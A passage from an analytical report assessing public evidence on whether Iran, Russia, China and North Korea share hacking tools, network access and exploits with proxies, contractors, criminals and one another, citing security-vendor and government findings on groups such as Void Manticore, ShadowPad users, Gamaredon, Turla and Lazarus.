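| Targets or stolen data | An Israeli accusation about UN peacekeepers' files | Nothing specific in public | One ship, inferred from timing |

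An unnamed Lebanese security expert quoted by Worldcrunch told Kayhan-London, an Iranian exile newspaper, that Iran funds Hezbollah's hacking unit, Cedar. He said the unit had more than 300 hackers and that its budget had grown by 600% since Israel's 2024 attack on Hezbollah through its pagers. He gave no starting figure, so the percentage doesn't show how large the budget is. Nobody appears to have confirmed any of this.

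The evidence on training is also weak. Kurdsat News' *Lebanese Hezbollah is developing its cyber capabilities with Iranian funding and training* (April 2022) reported that a magazine had published a Carnegie Endowment report according to which an Iranian team trained Hezbollah operatives, whose main task was to collect intelligence on Lebanese state institutions. The story is plausible, but this is a third-hand account that names no course, date or participant.

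The most concrete clue that Iran has shared hacking tools dates from 2015, when Check Point exposed a hacking campaign called Volatile Cedar. Check Point did not say who was behind it, though other experts thought it looked like Hezbollah's work. The Christian Science Monitor reported that code on one victim's server contained the alias of a member of the ITSEC team, an Iranian hacking group. That could mean an Iranian took part, but hackers often reuse scripts that still contain the original author's name, and an unrelated Iranian could have broken into the same server. The alias would be evidence of shared private code only if someone showed that the code was not in general circulation.

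The hospital case is stronger because a government made a specific accusation. In late November 2023, attackers hacked Ziv hospital in northern Israel. Israel's cyber directorate, army and domestic security service investigated and blamed Agrius, a group within Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. Israel Defense's *Iran Behind Attempted Cyber Attack on Israeli Hospital, Says Nation’s Cyber Directorate* (2023) reports that Agrius acted with the involvement of Hezbollah's Lebanese Cedar units, and names their commander. Lebanese Cedar is generally thought to be another name for Volatile Cedar. The attackers failed to disrupt the hospital but stole data, amounting to 300,000 patient records according to Calcalist's *Iran and Hezbollah were behind cyberattack on Israeli hospital*.

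Neither account explains what Hezbollah's hackers contributed. They may have received access from Agrius, supplied it, or only helped with Hebrew documents. Israel, which made the accusation, was at war with both parties and published no technical evidence that others could check. The accusation is good evidence that Israeli investigators believe the two groups work together, but it doesn't show that Iran gave Hezbollah a tool.

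Israel has also accused Iran of stealing information for Hezbollah. Israeli defence minister Benny Gantz said that Iranian security institutions, working with Hezbollah, had launched an operation to steal material about the deployments of the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon. According to Crisis Group, the force replied that it had received no direct information about the alleged incident. This would be a transfer of data rather than tools, and the only public support for it is Gantz's statement.

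The evidence on hacking is surprisingly thin, given how extensive Iran's military help to Hezbollah is. In March 2026, two people familiar with the Guards' activities told Reuters that the Guards had rebuilt Hezbollah's military command after Israel's 2024 offensive and had filled gaps with Iranian officers (Arab News, *How Iran’s IRGC rebooted Lebanon’s Hezbollah to be ready for war*, 2026). With its own officers inside the group, Iran has less reason than most sponsors to worry about how the group will use a tool. Yosi Karadi, the head of Israel's cyber directorate, says in Ynetnews' *As Israel pounds Iran, cyberspace becomes a battlefield of its own* that Iran and Hezbollah "cooperate closely" in the cyber field. This makes Iranian help with hacking likely, but doesn't show what it consists of.

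Hezbollah can also find skilled people in Lebanon. *Hezbollah in the Digital Sphere*, by the Israeli research centre Alma, links a hacking group called BQT.Lock to Hezbollah and identifies the group's leader as a student of computer and communications engineering in Beirut. If that is right, at least some of Hezbollah's hacking ability comes from university education, and a new Lebanese tool isn't necessarily the result of Iranian training.

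The public evidence suggests that Iran has not supplied Hamas with hacking tools. Google described three Hamas-linked groups that mostly used basic backdoors they had written themselves, publicly available remote-control programs, and software bought on criminal forums to disguise their malware. One group showed more skill in September 2023, when it targeted Israeli software engineers with a backdoor that had versions for Windows, Mac and Linux. Google described the group as maturing and did not mention outside help. Google also saw no rise in Hamas-linked hacking before the attack of 7 October 2023 and no significant activity in the months after, which would be surprising if Iran had supplied new tools for the war.

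A fourth group, WIRTE, remained active. Check Point Research, which considers it affiliated with Hamas, found that the group's custom malware shared unusual code with SameCoin, a data-destroying program, or wiper, that attackers used against Israel in February and October 2024. Because the shared code links SameCoin to WIRTE's own earlier work, there is little reason to suspect a foreign supplier. Iran did give Hamas publicity. Personas run from Iran praised its cause and spread its messages. Ynetnews' *Iran's cyber blitz on Israel, US packs limited punch, Google study reveals* says Google's findings confirm Tehran's "minimal interest" in supporting Hamas during the war, but Google itself was more careful.

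The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, are a different case because Iran may have given them a target. According to Amazon's cloud company AWS, Imperial Kitten, a group that works for the Guards, searched for one ship's location on 27 January 2024 using data from AIS, the system through which ships broadcast their positions. On 1 February US Central Command reported that the Houthis had fired a missile at the same ship, without effect. That day the Houthis claimed to have hit an American merchant ship, the KOI, with several missiles (The Hacker News, 2025).

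AWS treats the search and the strike as connected, and the fact that both involved the same ship gives this some support. But a ship's position is out of date within hours, so a search on 27 January could not by itself have guided a missile five days later. Someone may have kept tracking the ship, or the Guards may only have passed on its name as a good target. The Houthis could also have chosen it without help, since ships broadcast their positions publicly over AIS and the Houthis were already attacking Red Sea shipping regularly. No messages between the Guards and the Houthis about the ship have become public. The evidence is a coincidence in time, like the simultaneous announcements on the lowest rung of the ladder, although such a specific search is harder to fake than an announcement.

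### Hand-offs between Iran's own teams

The clearest evidence is of sharing within the Iranian state. In *Bad Karma, No Justice*, Check Point Research (2024) followed two groups that it ties to the Ministry of Intelligence. Scarred Manticore spies quietly and steals email, while Void Manticore wipes computers and publishes stolen files under invented names.

Scarred Manticore had been in one Israeli network for over a year, and was active on the infected machine at the exact moment a new and much cruder implant appeared there. Soon afterwards a different set of internet addresses began using the network, and one of the first actions recorded from them used an administrator's account. In at least one case, Void Manticore arrived with a program that already contained an administrator's password. The attacks ended with a wiper called BiBi, after Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's nickname.

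Turla had to search thousands of addresses to find the Iranian implants it wanted to use, whereas Void Manticore logged in with working credentials while the group that had broken in earlier was still there. That timing is hard to explain if Void Manticore stole the access. Microsoft had also reported the same division of labour in the destructive attacks on Albania in 2022, by groups it tracked as Storm-0861 and Storm-0842. Again, the first group had been inside for more than a year. Because two companies reported this pattern in two countries, coincidence is unlikely, and the case belongs on the second-highest rung, access passed between groups.

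This case is less relevant to proxies because both groups seem to belong to the same ministry, so the hand-off may just be one department passing work to another. Sergey Shykevich, Check Point's threat intelligence manager, told Dark Reading that a decision-maker steps in when a conflict escalates. If so, someone has authority over both teams, whereas a sponsor often lacks that authority over a militia.

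Shulman, Mimran and colleagues (2024) at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, studied UNC1860, a group that is probably part of the ministry and strongly resembles Scarred Manticore. In *UNC1860 and the Temple of Oats*, they called the group a "probable initial access provider", mainly on the evidence of two control programs with menus and buttons. An operator with no knowledge of the victim's network could use these programs to run commands and move files through implants already in place. The researchers concluded that UNC1860 had used the programs to give an outside team remote access.

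UNC1860 could have built a convenient program for its own less experienced staff, so the program alone doesn't prove that outsiders used it. Shulman and colleagues had other reasons for their conclusion. In 2019 and 2020 they investigated networks that both UNC1860 and APT34 had entered, sometimes one first and sometimes the other. In March 2024 Israel's cyber directorate learned of wiper attacks on local governments, universities and service companies, in which investigators found two tools that Mandiant attributes only to UNC1860. However, Mandiant could not independently confirm that UNC1860 had provided access for the attacks on Israel in October 2023 or on Albania in 2022. Its evidence that a hand-off happened is therefore weaker than Check Point's, but its evidence of how the ministry might organise one is better.

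Scarred Manticore, the spying group, used an advanced set of implants called Liontail that is hard to detect. Void Manticore worked mostly by hand, with public software and its own wipers. As far as Check Point could see, Scarred Manticore gave it access, passwords and knowledge of the network, but not Liontail. This is roughly what Smeets's argument about worn-out tools predicts, because a wiper attack would soon have exposed Liontail.

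Handing over access also risks exposing the spies, because investigators who come to study the wiper may find them. Check Point was able to describe the hand-off because this happened. The ministry apparently took that risk more than once, perhaps because it had little left to learn from the networks after a year of reading their email.

The ministry's groups share some cruder material more freely. According to Check Point Research, the wiper in the first attack on Albania used a commercial disk-access driver with the same licence key as an older wiper, ZeroCleare. Several groups linked to the ministry had used ZeroCleare. The match suggests a common source but doesn't show how the key spread.

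### Access for ransomware gangs

Iranian hackers have also passed access to criminals. On 28 August 2024 the FBI, CISA and the US Defense Department's cyber crime centre issued *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (CISA, 2024), about a group that had broken into American schools, financial companies, hospitals, defence firms and local governments, as well as organisations in Israel, Azerbaijan and the United Arab Emirates. According to CISA (2024), security companies call the group Pioneer Kitten, and FBI investigators had connected it with Iran's government and an Iranian IT company.

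According to the AHA's summary for American hospitals (2024), the group obtained access for espionage and then worked with ransomware gangs that appeared to have Russian ties. The group had been attacking American organisations since 2017. The agencies said it helped carry out ransomware attacks and profited from them.

This is one of the better-supported cases of hackers passing on access, because the FBI had investigated the group and published the finding under its own name. The FBI did not publish the messages or payments behind the finding, so it falls short of the ladder's top rung. But it's doubtful that the Iranian state gave anything to anyone. Hackers who work for a government and share in a criminal's ransom may be running a side business with access that their employer paid for. If Tehran did not approve, this was closer to Peter Williams selling his company's exploits than to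 a state supplying a proxy. If it did approve, it chose to work with criminals it doesn't control, presumably because the victims were American and the money was useful.

Void Manticore, one of the ministry's most visible destructive teams, also buys some of what it needs from criminals. Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) notes that the team has relied on underground criminal services to get into networks and to obtain malware. A proxy with similar tools could have got them from the same sellers.

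### Fronts and sympathisers

During Iran's war with Israel in June 2025, and again in the 2026 war with Israel and the United States, dozens of groups announced attacks in Iran's name. Some were volunteers, and others were cover names for the state's own hackers. Any claim that Iran shared tools has to separate the two first, because the state using a tool under a cover name isn't sharing it.

In November 2023, hackers using the cover name CyberAv3ngers took over control equipment at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and left a message saying that any equipment made in Israel was a legal target. CSIS cites CISA's count of at least 75 compromised devices, 34 of them in American water and wastewater systems, and reports that the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the Guards' cyber command for directing the operation. The sanctions are a formal accusation against named people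 and a named unit, but no court has tested them. Google traces the persona to 2020, judges that the Guards probably back it, and thinks it has overstated or invented many of its attacks.

Handala, named after a Palestinian cartoon character, is also a front, and the evidence became much stronger in 2026. Google first noted the name in December 2023, when Handala claimed a wiper attack on the Israeli government and banks. The Israeli cyber directorate blamed that attack on an Iranian group, which it did not name. In March 2026 Check Point Research identified Handala as one of three personas of Void Manticore, along with Karma, which targeted Israel, and Homeland Justice, which targets Albania. Attacks under all three names used the same methods, and their wipers shared code. In some cases the attackers signed the notes they left on a victim's network as Karma but released the stolen data through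 Handala.

Check Point suggests Karma and Handala may have begun as two teams in one organisation and later merged under a single name. Either way, the matching code is evidence of one operator and should not count as sharing between three groups. CSIS lists Handala among the groups not yet officially tied to Iran's government, but Karadi, the Israeli cyber chief, now links it to the ministry.

In 2026 Handala's attacks reached the United States, where the victims included the medical technology company Stryker. The group's tools had not improved much. Check Point found mostly manual work, public software and simple wipers, one of which the attackers had probably written with the help of AI. After the ceasefire in April, Handala announced that it was temporarily postponing its attacks (Klepper, 2026, *Shaky ceasefire unlikely to stop cyberattacks from Iran-linked hackers for long*, Associated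 Press). The group seems to take its timing from a government, although independent supporters might also have paused.

It is harder to tell what Iran has given the sympathisers. CSIS cites an analysis of more than 250,000 Telegram messages from over 178 groups during the June 2025 war. The groups mobilised as soon as the air strikes began, and they exchanged attack scripts and details of software flaws. CSIS thinks the pattern suggests that someone was directing them. But volunteers who follow the same news and read the same channels could behave in much the same way, and they have always traded scripts, so the messages don't show that a government supplied the groups.

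The most direct claim that Iran supplies these groups comes from Michael Freeman, head of threat intelligence at the security company Armis. He said in Axios' *Iran leans on hacktivist proxies in wake of Israeli, U.S. strikes* that Iranian state hackers had been giving tools and techniques to pro-Iran hacktivists since Israel's strikes began on 13 June 2025, and that the hacktivists were using them against critical infrastructure. If true, this would be the kind of transfer that is missing elsewhere. But the article names no tool, recipient or victim, and no other company in it reports the same thing. An analyst at another firm, Recorded Future, told Axios that most of the groups' claimed attacks, which typically flood a website with traffic, were unverified.

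Freeman also said that a hacker tied to a well-known Russian state team had been sharing tools and advice in a pro-Iran hacktivist group. A year later, *How Does Iran Run Its Cyber War?* (Dilshad Hussein, 2026), an Arabic article for the American-funded broadcaster Alhurra, said that Russian and Chinese advisers were helping a cyber network run by the Guards. It relied on four Iranian opposition leaders, who have an obvious interest in the story being believed. Both claims are unconfirmed. Even if they are true, one person giving advice in a chat group would not amount to Russian policy.

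### Iran's best tools

There is no public evidence that Iran has given its best tools to any proxy outside the state. The most advanced Iranian tools that researchers have described are probably the implants used by UNC1860 and Scarred Manticore. Some wait for instructions instead of contacting a command server, and one uses a component of an Iranian antivirus program, adapted to protect the attackers' files. No published findings show that Hezbollah, Hamas-linked hackers, the Houthis or volunteer hacktivists have these implants. Polonium, the group most likely to have received them, had simple programs of its own.

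The closest thing to an exception is UNC1860's pair of control programs. A partner could have used one of them to operate some very good implants without having their code or knowing how they worked. This resembles hosted access, and it would let the owner keep most of the advantages of secrecy. But the partner Mandiant had in mind was probably another team in the ministry, and nobody has reported a militia using the programs.

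Iran may have made transfers that researchers could not have seen. Freilich thinks it may be holding back its most advanced capabilities for the right circumstances, and an unused tool can't turn up on a victim's machine. Simple tools may also have been enough for the proxies. By his account, most of Iran's destructive operations through 2023 were unsophisticated and hit poorly defended targets, so a proxy doing the same work had little need for anything better.

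## How do tools move between agencies, contractors and criminals inside Russia, China and North Korea?

The Iranian hand-off described above took place inside one ministry, and the best-documented cases in other countries also involve parties that serve a single government. The inequality from the second section helps explain this. If two teams work for the same state, whatever one collects with the other's tool reaches the same leaders, so the return *R* is large. The state takes on little extra blame, because a victim who holds it responsible for either team's work is right. Neither team is likely to turn the tool on the other. The tool still wears out faster with two users, but the state that bears this loss also gets the benefit.

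This reasoning treats a state as a single owner, which is only roughly true. Chinese agencies buy from competing companies, Russia's intelligence services are rivals, and North Korea's leader deliberately keeps his agencies competing for his favour.

### ShadowPad

ShadowPad, like Regin, is a modular implant. Researchers first found it in mid-2017, after hackers had hidden it in software made by NetSarang. According to MITRE's *ShadowPad* (2021), analysts originally thought only APT41, a Chinese group, used it. The security company Trend Micro reports that several other groups aligned with China have shared it since 2019. These groups appear to include teams from both the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and the army, so the implant has probably passed between agencies.

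It isn't clear whether the groups lend ShadowPad to each other or buy it. In 2021, Hsieh and Chen of the research team SentinelLabs wrote that only a limited set of users could get ShadowPad, whereas its predecessor, PlugX, was on public sale. According to Global Security Mag's *SentinelLabs releases in-depth study on ShadowPad malware* (2021), someone was likely selling ShadowPad privately, probably one plugin at a time. If so, two groups that use it may have no connection beyond a shared supplier.

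Users don't all seem to get the same version of a tool. In 2026 Trend Micro described a group, SHADOW-EARTH-053, whose copies lacked the disguises found in other groups' versions. The company inferred that the group had only an older builder, a program that produces finished copies, and not the source code. A supplier that shares only an older builder loses less, because defenders who learn to recognise the old version may still miss the new one.

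ShadowPad has also turned up alongside ransomware. In 2025 Trend Micro reported that intruders had targeted 21 companies in 15 countries with a similar set of malware over seven months, and in some of these incidents had deployed a previously unreported type of ransomware. Two cases in Europe, which looked like the work of one intruder, both involved ShadowPad. Spies may have been earning money on the side, criminals may have obtained a copy of ShadowPad, or the ransomware may have been there to hide espionage. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

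### The Exchange exploits of 2021

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft fixed four flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and said that a group in China it called Hafnium was already exploiting them. ESET's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021) soon counted more than ten groups using the flaws and over 5,000 affected servers. Most of this is not evidence of sharing, since anyone can study a fix and work out the flaw behind it.

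Tick, LuckyMouse and Calypso started their attacks before the patch came out, and ESET judged that they probably already had an exploit, according to e-ChannelNews. Recorded Future, another security company, drew the same conclusion from ESET's dates, which put the three groups' first attacks in late February and early March.

Independent discovery is a poor explanation for that timing. If three groups had each found the flaws separately and started using them on a random day in the year before the fix, the chance of all three starting in the last week would be about 1 in 140,000. Something probably prompted them all at once. Hafnium, or whoever supplied it, may have learned that a fix was coming and shared the exploit while it still worked, when the owner had the least to lose by sharing it.

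The other possible explanation is a leak. On 23 February Microsoft had sent details of the flaws to security companies through its advance-warning programme, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft was investigating whether one of them had leaked those details. A leak after that date would fit the timing of the late-February attacks as well as a deliberate hand-over would, and it would mean that no state had passed anything on.

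Even the number of early groups is uncertain. Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* mentions three clusters that the security company FireEye had seen using the flaws since January. Because companies name groups differently, these could be some of ESET's groups or new ones. There is good evidence that several groups had access to the flaws before the fix, but how they got it is unknown.

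In July 2021 the United States said with high confidence that hackers affiliated with the Ministry of State Security had carried out the Exchange campaign. In 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with taking part in it while working for private companies in Shanghai. If the charges are true, contractors had the exploit from early on, but no court had tested the charges when prosecutors announced them.

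### One group opens the door for another

Shared access to a hacked network is stronger evidence of cooperation than a shared implant. Trend Micro's *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns* (October 2025) describes two groups the company had long tracked separately. Earth Estries mostly spies on telephone companies and governments. Earth Naga, better known as Flax Typhoon, concentrates on Taiwan.

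In March 2025, Trend Micro saw a ShadowPad implant arrive at a Southeast Asian government agency through a live session of CrowDoor, a backdoor that Earth Estries uses. The implant then contacted a command server linked to Earth Naga's known machines. Trend Micro had seen something similar in November 2024 at a mobile phone retailer in the Asia-Pacific region. It also found signs of an earlier attempt in late 2023, when its own product blocked Earth Naga's tools.

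Trend Micro treats a case like this as probable cooperation only if it passes three tests. There must be no sign that one group hijacked the other, the second group's malware must arrive in the same process or network session, and analysts must be unable to attribute that malware or its command server to the first group. The hijacking test matters most because Turla has a record of hijacking other groups, but investigators could miss a hijack.

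The weak point is the identification of Earth Naga. So many Chinese groups use ShadowPad that the implant alone can't show which group was involved, and the attribution depends heavily on the command server. If a common supplier runs such servers for several customers, Earth Estries may have been using a new product rather than helping Earth Naga. Trend Micro is cautious, writing that Earth Estries "appeared" to have provided access, and it had earlier attributed the two groups' overlapping tools to a shared "digital quartermaster". It also found both groups in the same telecommunications companies in 2025 and counted those as separate break-ins.

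I think cooperation is the more likely explanation, because the pattern appeared in more than one victim. Trend Micro suspects that only a few groups get this kind of access, partly because of the risk of exposure. One of the two parties may be a company rather than an agency, since in January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, for its part in Flax Typhoon's intrusions.

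### i-Soon, and the state's claim on new flaws

The best evidence of how Chinese contractors work is a set of several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking company, that someone posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2024. The files include contracts, brochures and staff chats. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating how the files leaked, which in effect confirmed that they were real. The company's customers were mainly police bureaus, state security offices and parts of the army.

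i-Soon may have exaggerated in its brochure, but American prosecutors later described much the same business. In March 2025 they charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They say i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two security ministries and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Bureaus commissioned some jobs, while in others i-Soon hacked a victim on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. It also taught police officers to hack without its help.

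The chats and contracts are the strongest kind of evidence, and they show that some stolen data is sold inside China, which malware analysis can't establish. A contractor that steals data before finding a buyer chooses which agencies to tell about it, and has good reason to offer the same files to more than one.

Contractors also deal with one another. In 2023 Chengdu 404 sued i-Soon over a software contract. American prosecutors had earlier charged Chengdu 404 staff over APT41's intrusions. The lawsuit doesn't show that the two companies traded hacking tools, but ordinary business like this would be an easy way for a tool such as ShadowPad to spread.

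The Chinese government also learns early about flaws that others find. Under rules in force since September 2021, makers of software and network equipment must report a new flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules forbid researchers to give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Researchers at the Atlantic Council traced the information from that ministry to other state bodies, including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security.

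It is less certain that hackers use the reports the ministry receives. Microsoft said in 2022 that a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the rules. Several Chinese groups were already using the same zero-days in Exchange six months before the rules took effect, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. The software's maker is also about to fix a reported flaw, so the flaw would be most useful to an intelligence service that could write an exploit within days and already knew whom to attack.

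An older case suggests how an exploit could pass from a Chinese researcher to hackers. In November 2018 the researcher won a prize at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest in Chengdu, with an exploit for the iPhone. Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that before the fix, hackers had used an almost identical exploit against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and that American officials had traced it to the contest. The account relies partly on unnamed officials, but the short time between the contest and the fix makes another source unlikely.

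### Gamaredon and Turla

Russia's clearest case involves Gamaredon and Turla, two hacking groups that outsiders had thought of as opposites. Gamaredon breaks into Ukrainian government computers by the hundreds or thousands and makes little effort to hide, while Turla, the group that took over Iran's servers, chooses a few important targets. Both belong to the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service. Ukraine's security service places Gamaredon in Centre 18, and Britain's NCSC places Turla in Centre 16, which intercepts foreign communications.

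In September 2025 ESET reported finding both Gamaredon and Turla on four Ukrainian machines. Gamaredon seemed to have broken in during January 2025, and Turla's implant, Kazuar, appeared there in February. On 27 February one of Gamaredon's tools restarted Kazuar on one machine, perhaps because Kazuar had crashed when the owner installed ESET's product. In April and June Gamaredon's tools installed a version of Kazuar on a total of three machines.

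ESET thought it "very likely" that Gamaredon had given Turla access. It thought Gamaredon was unlikely to have its own copy of Kazuar, because such a careless group would probably have used it on more than a handful of machines. ESET couldn't rule out that Turla had hijacked Gamaredon, because one Gamaredon tool contained a password-like token that let anyone who had it change the instructions the tool received. But it thought this unlikely, since Turla would still have had to reproduce Gamaredon's whole chain of tools.

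I find ESET's "high confidence" that Turla and Gamaredon cooperated reasonable, though Turla's history of hijacking other groups' systems is a real reason for doubt. ESET lists several earlier cases, including the servers of a Pakistani spying group and a criminal network of infected computers called Amadey. Trend Micro said it could not confirm ESET's findings. But Turla and Gamaredon work for the same service, and Ukraine's security service had reported an apparent joint campaign by their two centres in 2018. ESET had also shown in 2020 that Gamaredon gave access to another group, InvisiMole.

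The arrangement suits both groups. Gamaredon finds many machines, and Turla, which ESET saw on only seven Ukrainian machines in 18 months, can pick the valuable ones. Because the noisier Gamaredon went in first, Turla risked little until a machine had proved worth the trouble. In the Iranian case, the careful spies went first and let a noisier team in at the end of the operation. ESET adds that the fierce rivalries in Russian intelligence are mostly between services, so this cooperation between two FSB centres does not show that the FSB and the military's GRU give each other access in the same way.

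### Russian officers and criminals

Centre 18 has also employed criminals. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two of its officers with directing two hackers, Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov, who broke into Yahoo and individual email accounts. According to the charges, the officers gave Belan information that helped him avoid the police, and Belan used his access to Yahoo to make money for himself. Baratov, who lived in Canada, pleaded guilty and received a five-year sentence in 2018. His lawyers said he hadn't known he was working for Russian intelligence.

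The criminals gave the state passwords and stolen messages, and received money and protection. The charges don't describe the FSB giving either man an exploit or an implant. The FSB had little need to, since it had hired them for skills they already had.

Evil Corp is a gang that made its fortune from bank fraud and ransomware. The US Treasury said in 2019 that its leader, Maksim Yakubets, had been working for the FSB. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had set the gang to spy on and attack NATO countries. The evidence for these accusations is mostly secret, and they concern tasks rather than transfers of tools. They don't quite fit Maurer's category of sanctioning, in which the state tolerates criminals, because the officers allegedly also gave orders.

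### Lazarus and Kimsuky

Of the three countries, North Korea has the most centralised control over its hackers. According to *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), most of its hacking teams belong to a single military intelligence bureau that answers directly to Kim Jong-un. The paper splits the group formerly called Lazarus into six clusters and treats Kimsuky, which specialises in espionage, as a related family in the same bureau. Kim reorganises these units often, partly to stop any of them from becoming too powerful.

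*Inside DPRK Operations*, from the infrastructure-search company Hunt.io, looked for links between Lazarus and Kimsuky in their servers rather than their malware. The clues included reused certificates (files that identify a server), identical folder layouts and the same choices of hosting company. TechRadar's *Lazarus and Kimsuky prove why infrastructure-level analysis is crucial for cybersecurity* argues more broadly that the groups look less separate once an analyst compares their infrastructure, and mentions one set of reused certificates that connected twelve internet addresses.

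As evidence of a link, these findings fall somewhere between a shared address and shared private code. They could come from two teams that help each other, two teams with the same technical department, or one team that outsiders have mistaken for two.

Shared internet addresses are weaker evidence of a link between hacking teams in North Korea than in other countries. Clifford and colleagues count only 2,325 addresses in North Korea, against about 345 million in China, so its hackers have to work through relays abroad. The same researchers found North Koreans with fake identities in foreign IT jobs using the same VPN exits as hacking teams. Because North Koreans have so few routes to the internet, unrelated teams will sometimes share one. Matching certificates or folder layouts are better evidence, since a team doesn't get these from its internet connection.

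### Operation Double Barrel

*Operation Double Barrel*, a July 2026 report by the South Korean security company AhnLab, gave more reason to ask whether North Korea also shares tools with criminals. It compared two series of attacks from 2025 and the first half of 2026, both of which exploited flaws in security software that South Koreans need for online banking. A state-sponsored group installed backdoors for espionage in one series, and the attackers in the other installed Gunra, a type of ransomware.

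AhnLab's summary doesn't name the state group, but The Record's *North Korea’s Lazarus Group sharing tools with ransomware hackers* identifies it as Lazarus and says that it had put backdoors in at least 72 organisations in 2026 alone. According to The Record, the two sets of attackers used the same command servers, tools for gaining higher privileges and malware names, and both gave their files random four-character names before deleting them.

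They also had the same SSH key fingerprint. SSH is a standard program for logging in to a distant computer, and it uses a secret key to prove identity. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from that key, and two unrelated parties practically never produce the same one by chance. A match means both used the same machine, or somebody copied the key or set up several machines from one template. A shared key is stronger evidence than a shared address, because a key normally doesn't pass to a server's next tenant.

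AhnLab found a "high likelihood of technical linkage" but still declined to attribute the two series to one actor. It left open whether the groups had collaborated, used shared infrastructure or traded access. The Record suggests that state hackers may have been supplying tools and access to a smaller criminal group. That would differ from earlier cases in which North Koreans joined established ransomware schemes as affiliates, partners who carry out attacks with the scheme's software for a share of the ransom.

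A simpler explanation is that a Lazarus hacker joined Gunra as an affiliate. The FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2026), an advisory written with other American agencies and South Korea's police, describes Gunra as a service that opened a formal affiliate programme in January 2026. Gunra also recruits people to break into company networks for a share of the ransom, as CyberScoop's *U.S., South Korean government agencies caution to be on lookout for Gunra* reports. A Lazarus hacker who joined would have used his own exploits and servers, then installed Gunra's ransomware at the end. Investigators would then find what AhnLab found, even though the state had not passed any tools to a gang.

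Lazarus's incentives also favour this explanation. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked, so if Lazarus had lent zero-days to a gang, it would soon have lost its way into valuable targets. A hacker who wanted the ransom for himself or his unit might accept that loss, and Clifford and colleagues note that almost all North Korean clusters make money on the side, in some cases to pay for their own espionage. The affiliate explanation would be weaker if Gunra attacks with Lazarus's tools took place well before January 2026, though a gang may have private partners before it advertises for more.

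### Where something stolen goes first

These cases suggest that a stolen tool, file or way into a network usually spreads beyond the thief's employer, first to others who serve the same government. A company that learns a Chinese contractor has copied its files should assume that the contractor kept a copy and that several agencies may have bought one. In Russia the most likely next holder is a colleague in the same service, and in North Korea it is another team in the same bureau.

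The public record probably somewhat overstates how much states prefer to share tools at home rather than with foreign partners. Security companies notice sharing when they find two groups on the same victim's network, and groups that serve the same government are the most likely to target the same victims. A tool sent to a foreign partner might be used in a region where the company that could recognise it has few customers. However, i-Soon's files don't depend on what security companies noticed, and they also show the contractor selling mainly to offices of its own state.

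Recipients usually get only part of what the owner has. SHADOW-EARTH-053 apparently had an old builder without the source code, and Turla got into only a few of the many machines Gamaredon had compromised. Owners who limit what they share with colleagues would presumably be at least as careful with foreigners.

A government hacker who also earns money from crime can take a tool outside the state without anyone in government deciding to share it. If Lazarus hackers worked for Gunra, their exploits reached a ransomware operation before they reached any known ally of North Korea.

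## Have Russia, Iran, North Korea and China shared hacking tools with one another?

Nobody has publicly shown that Russia, Iran, North Korea or China gave one of the others a hacking tool. The evidence for other kinds of help is better. Russian companies have sold Iran equipment for monitoring its own population, North Korean hackers work through Russian internet addresses, and Russian and Iranian diplomats meet to discuss cyber security. Giving another government an exploit would be a much bigger step, though news reports often present this other help as a hacking alliance.

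Most of the reasons for sharing tools within one state don't apply between two states. If Russia lent Iran a tool, Russia would get only the intelligence Iran chose to pass back. Iran could also learn to recognise the tool on its own computers, which matters if Russia spies on Iran.

| Claim | How well established |
| --- | --- |
| Russian companies supplied Iran with surveillance and censorship systems | Well established, but these systems don't break into anything |
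| Russian specialists train Iran's state hackers | Plausible; the direct claims come from weak sources |
| Russia gave Iran exploits or implants | Weak |
| Russian and Iranian hacktivists coordinate their announcements | Likely for some groups |
| Russia's Gamaredon and North Korea's Lazarus cooperate | Possible; one overlap, which chance could explain |
| North Korean hackers work through Russian internet addresses | Well established; deliberate Russian help is uncertain |
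| China shares hacking tools with any of the other three | No well-known case |
| Iran and North Korea share hacking tools | No well-known case |

### Russia and Iran: agreements and surveillance equipment

Russia and Iran have had formal agreements for 25 years. In CSIS's *Understanding Russia-Iran Collaboration in Cyberspace* (2026), Nikita Shah and Justin Sherman list a 2001 treaty that set a framework for cooperation, a 2021 agreement on cyber and information security, and a 2025 strategic partnership treaty. They describe the 2021 agreement as largely defensive and concerned with threats to the two regimes' control. The 2025 treaty also covers stronger state control of the internet.

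Article 4 of the 2025 treaty between Russia and Iran goes beyond defence. Under it, the two countries' intelligence and security services "exchange information and experience" (Balmforth and Irish, 2026, *Russia supplies Iran with cyber support, spy imagery to hone attacks*, Reuters). Experience could include training in hacking. But Article 4 only permits these exchanges, and the services could have shared a tool secretly without it, so the treaty is weak evidence that they shared anything.

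The best-documented transfer is commercial. *Unpacking Russian-Iranian Private-Sector Cyber Connections* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the Iranian mobile operator Ariantel hired Protei, a Russian telecommunications company. Protei's products include deep packet inspection, which examines internet traffic as it passes and can block or slow it. Documents published by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab indicate that Protei is part of the system Iran uses to intercept communications. Together with other companies' products, its equipment could let the government monitor, redirect or cut off any Iranian's mobile service. CSIS dates the supply of Russian surveillance and censorship software to 2022–23.

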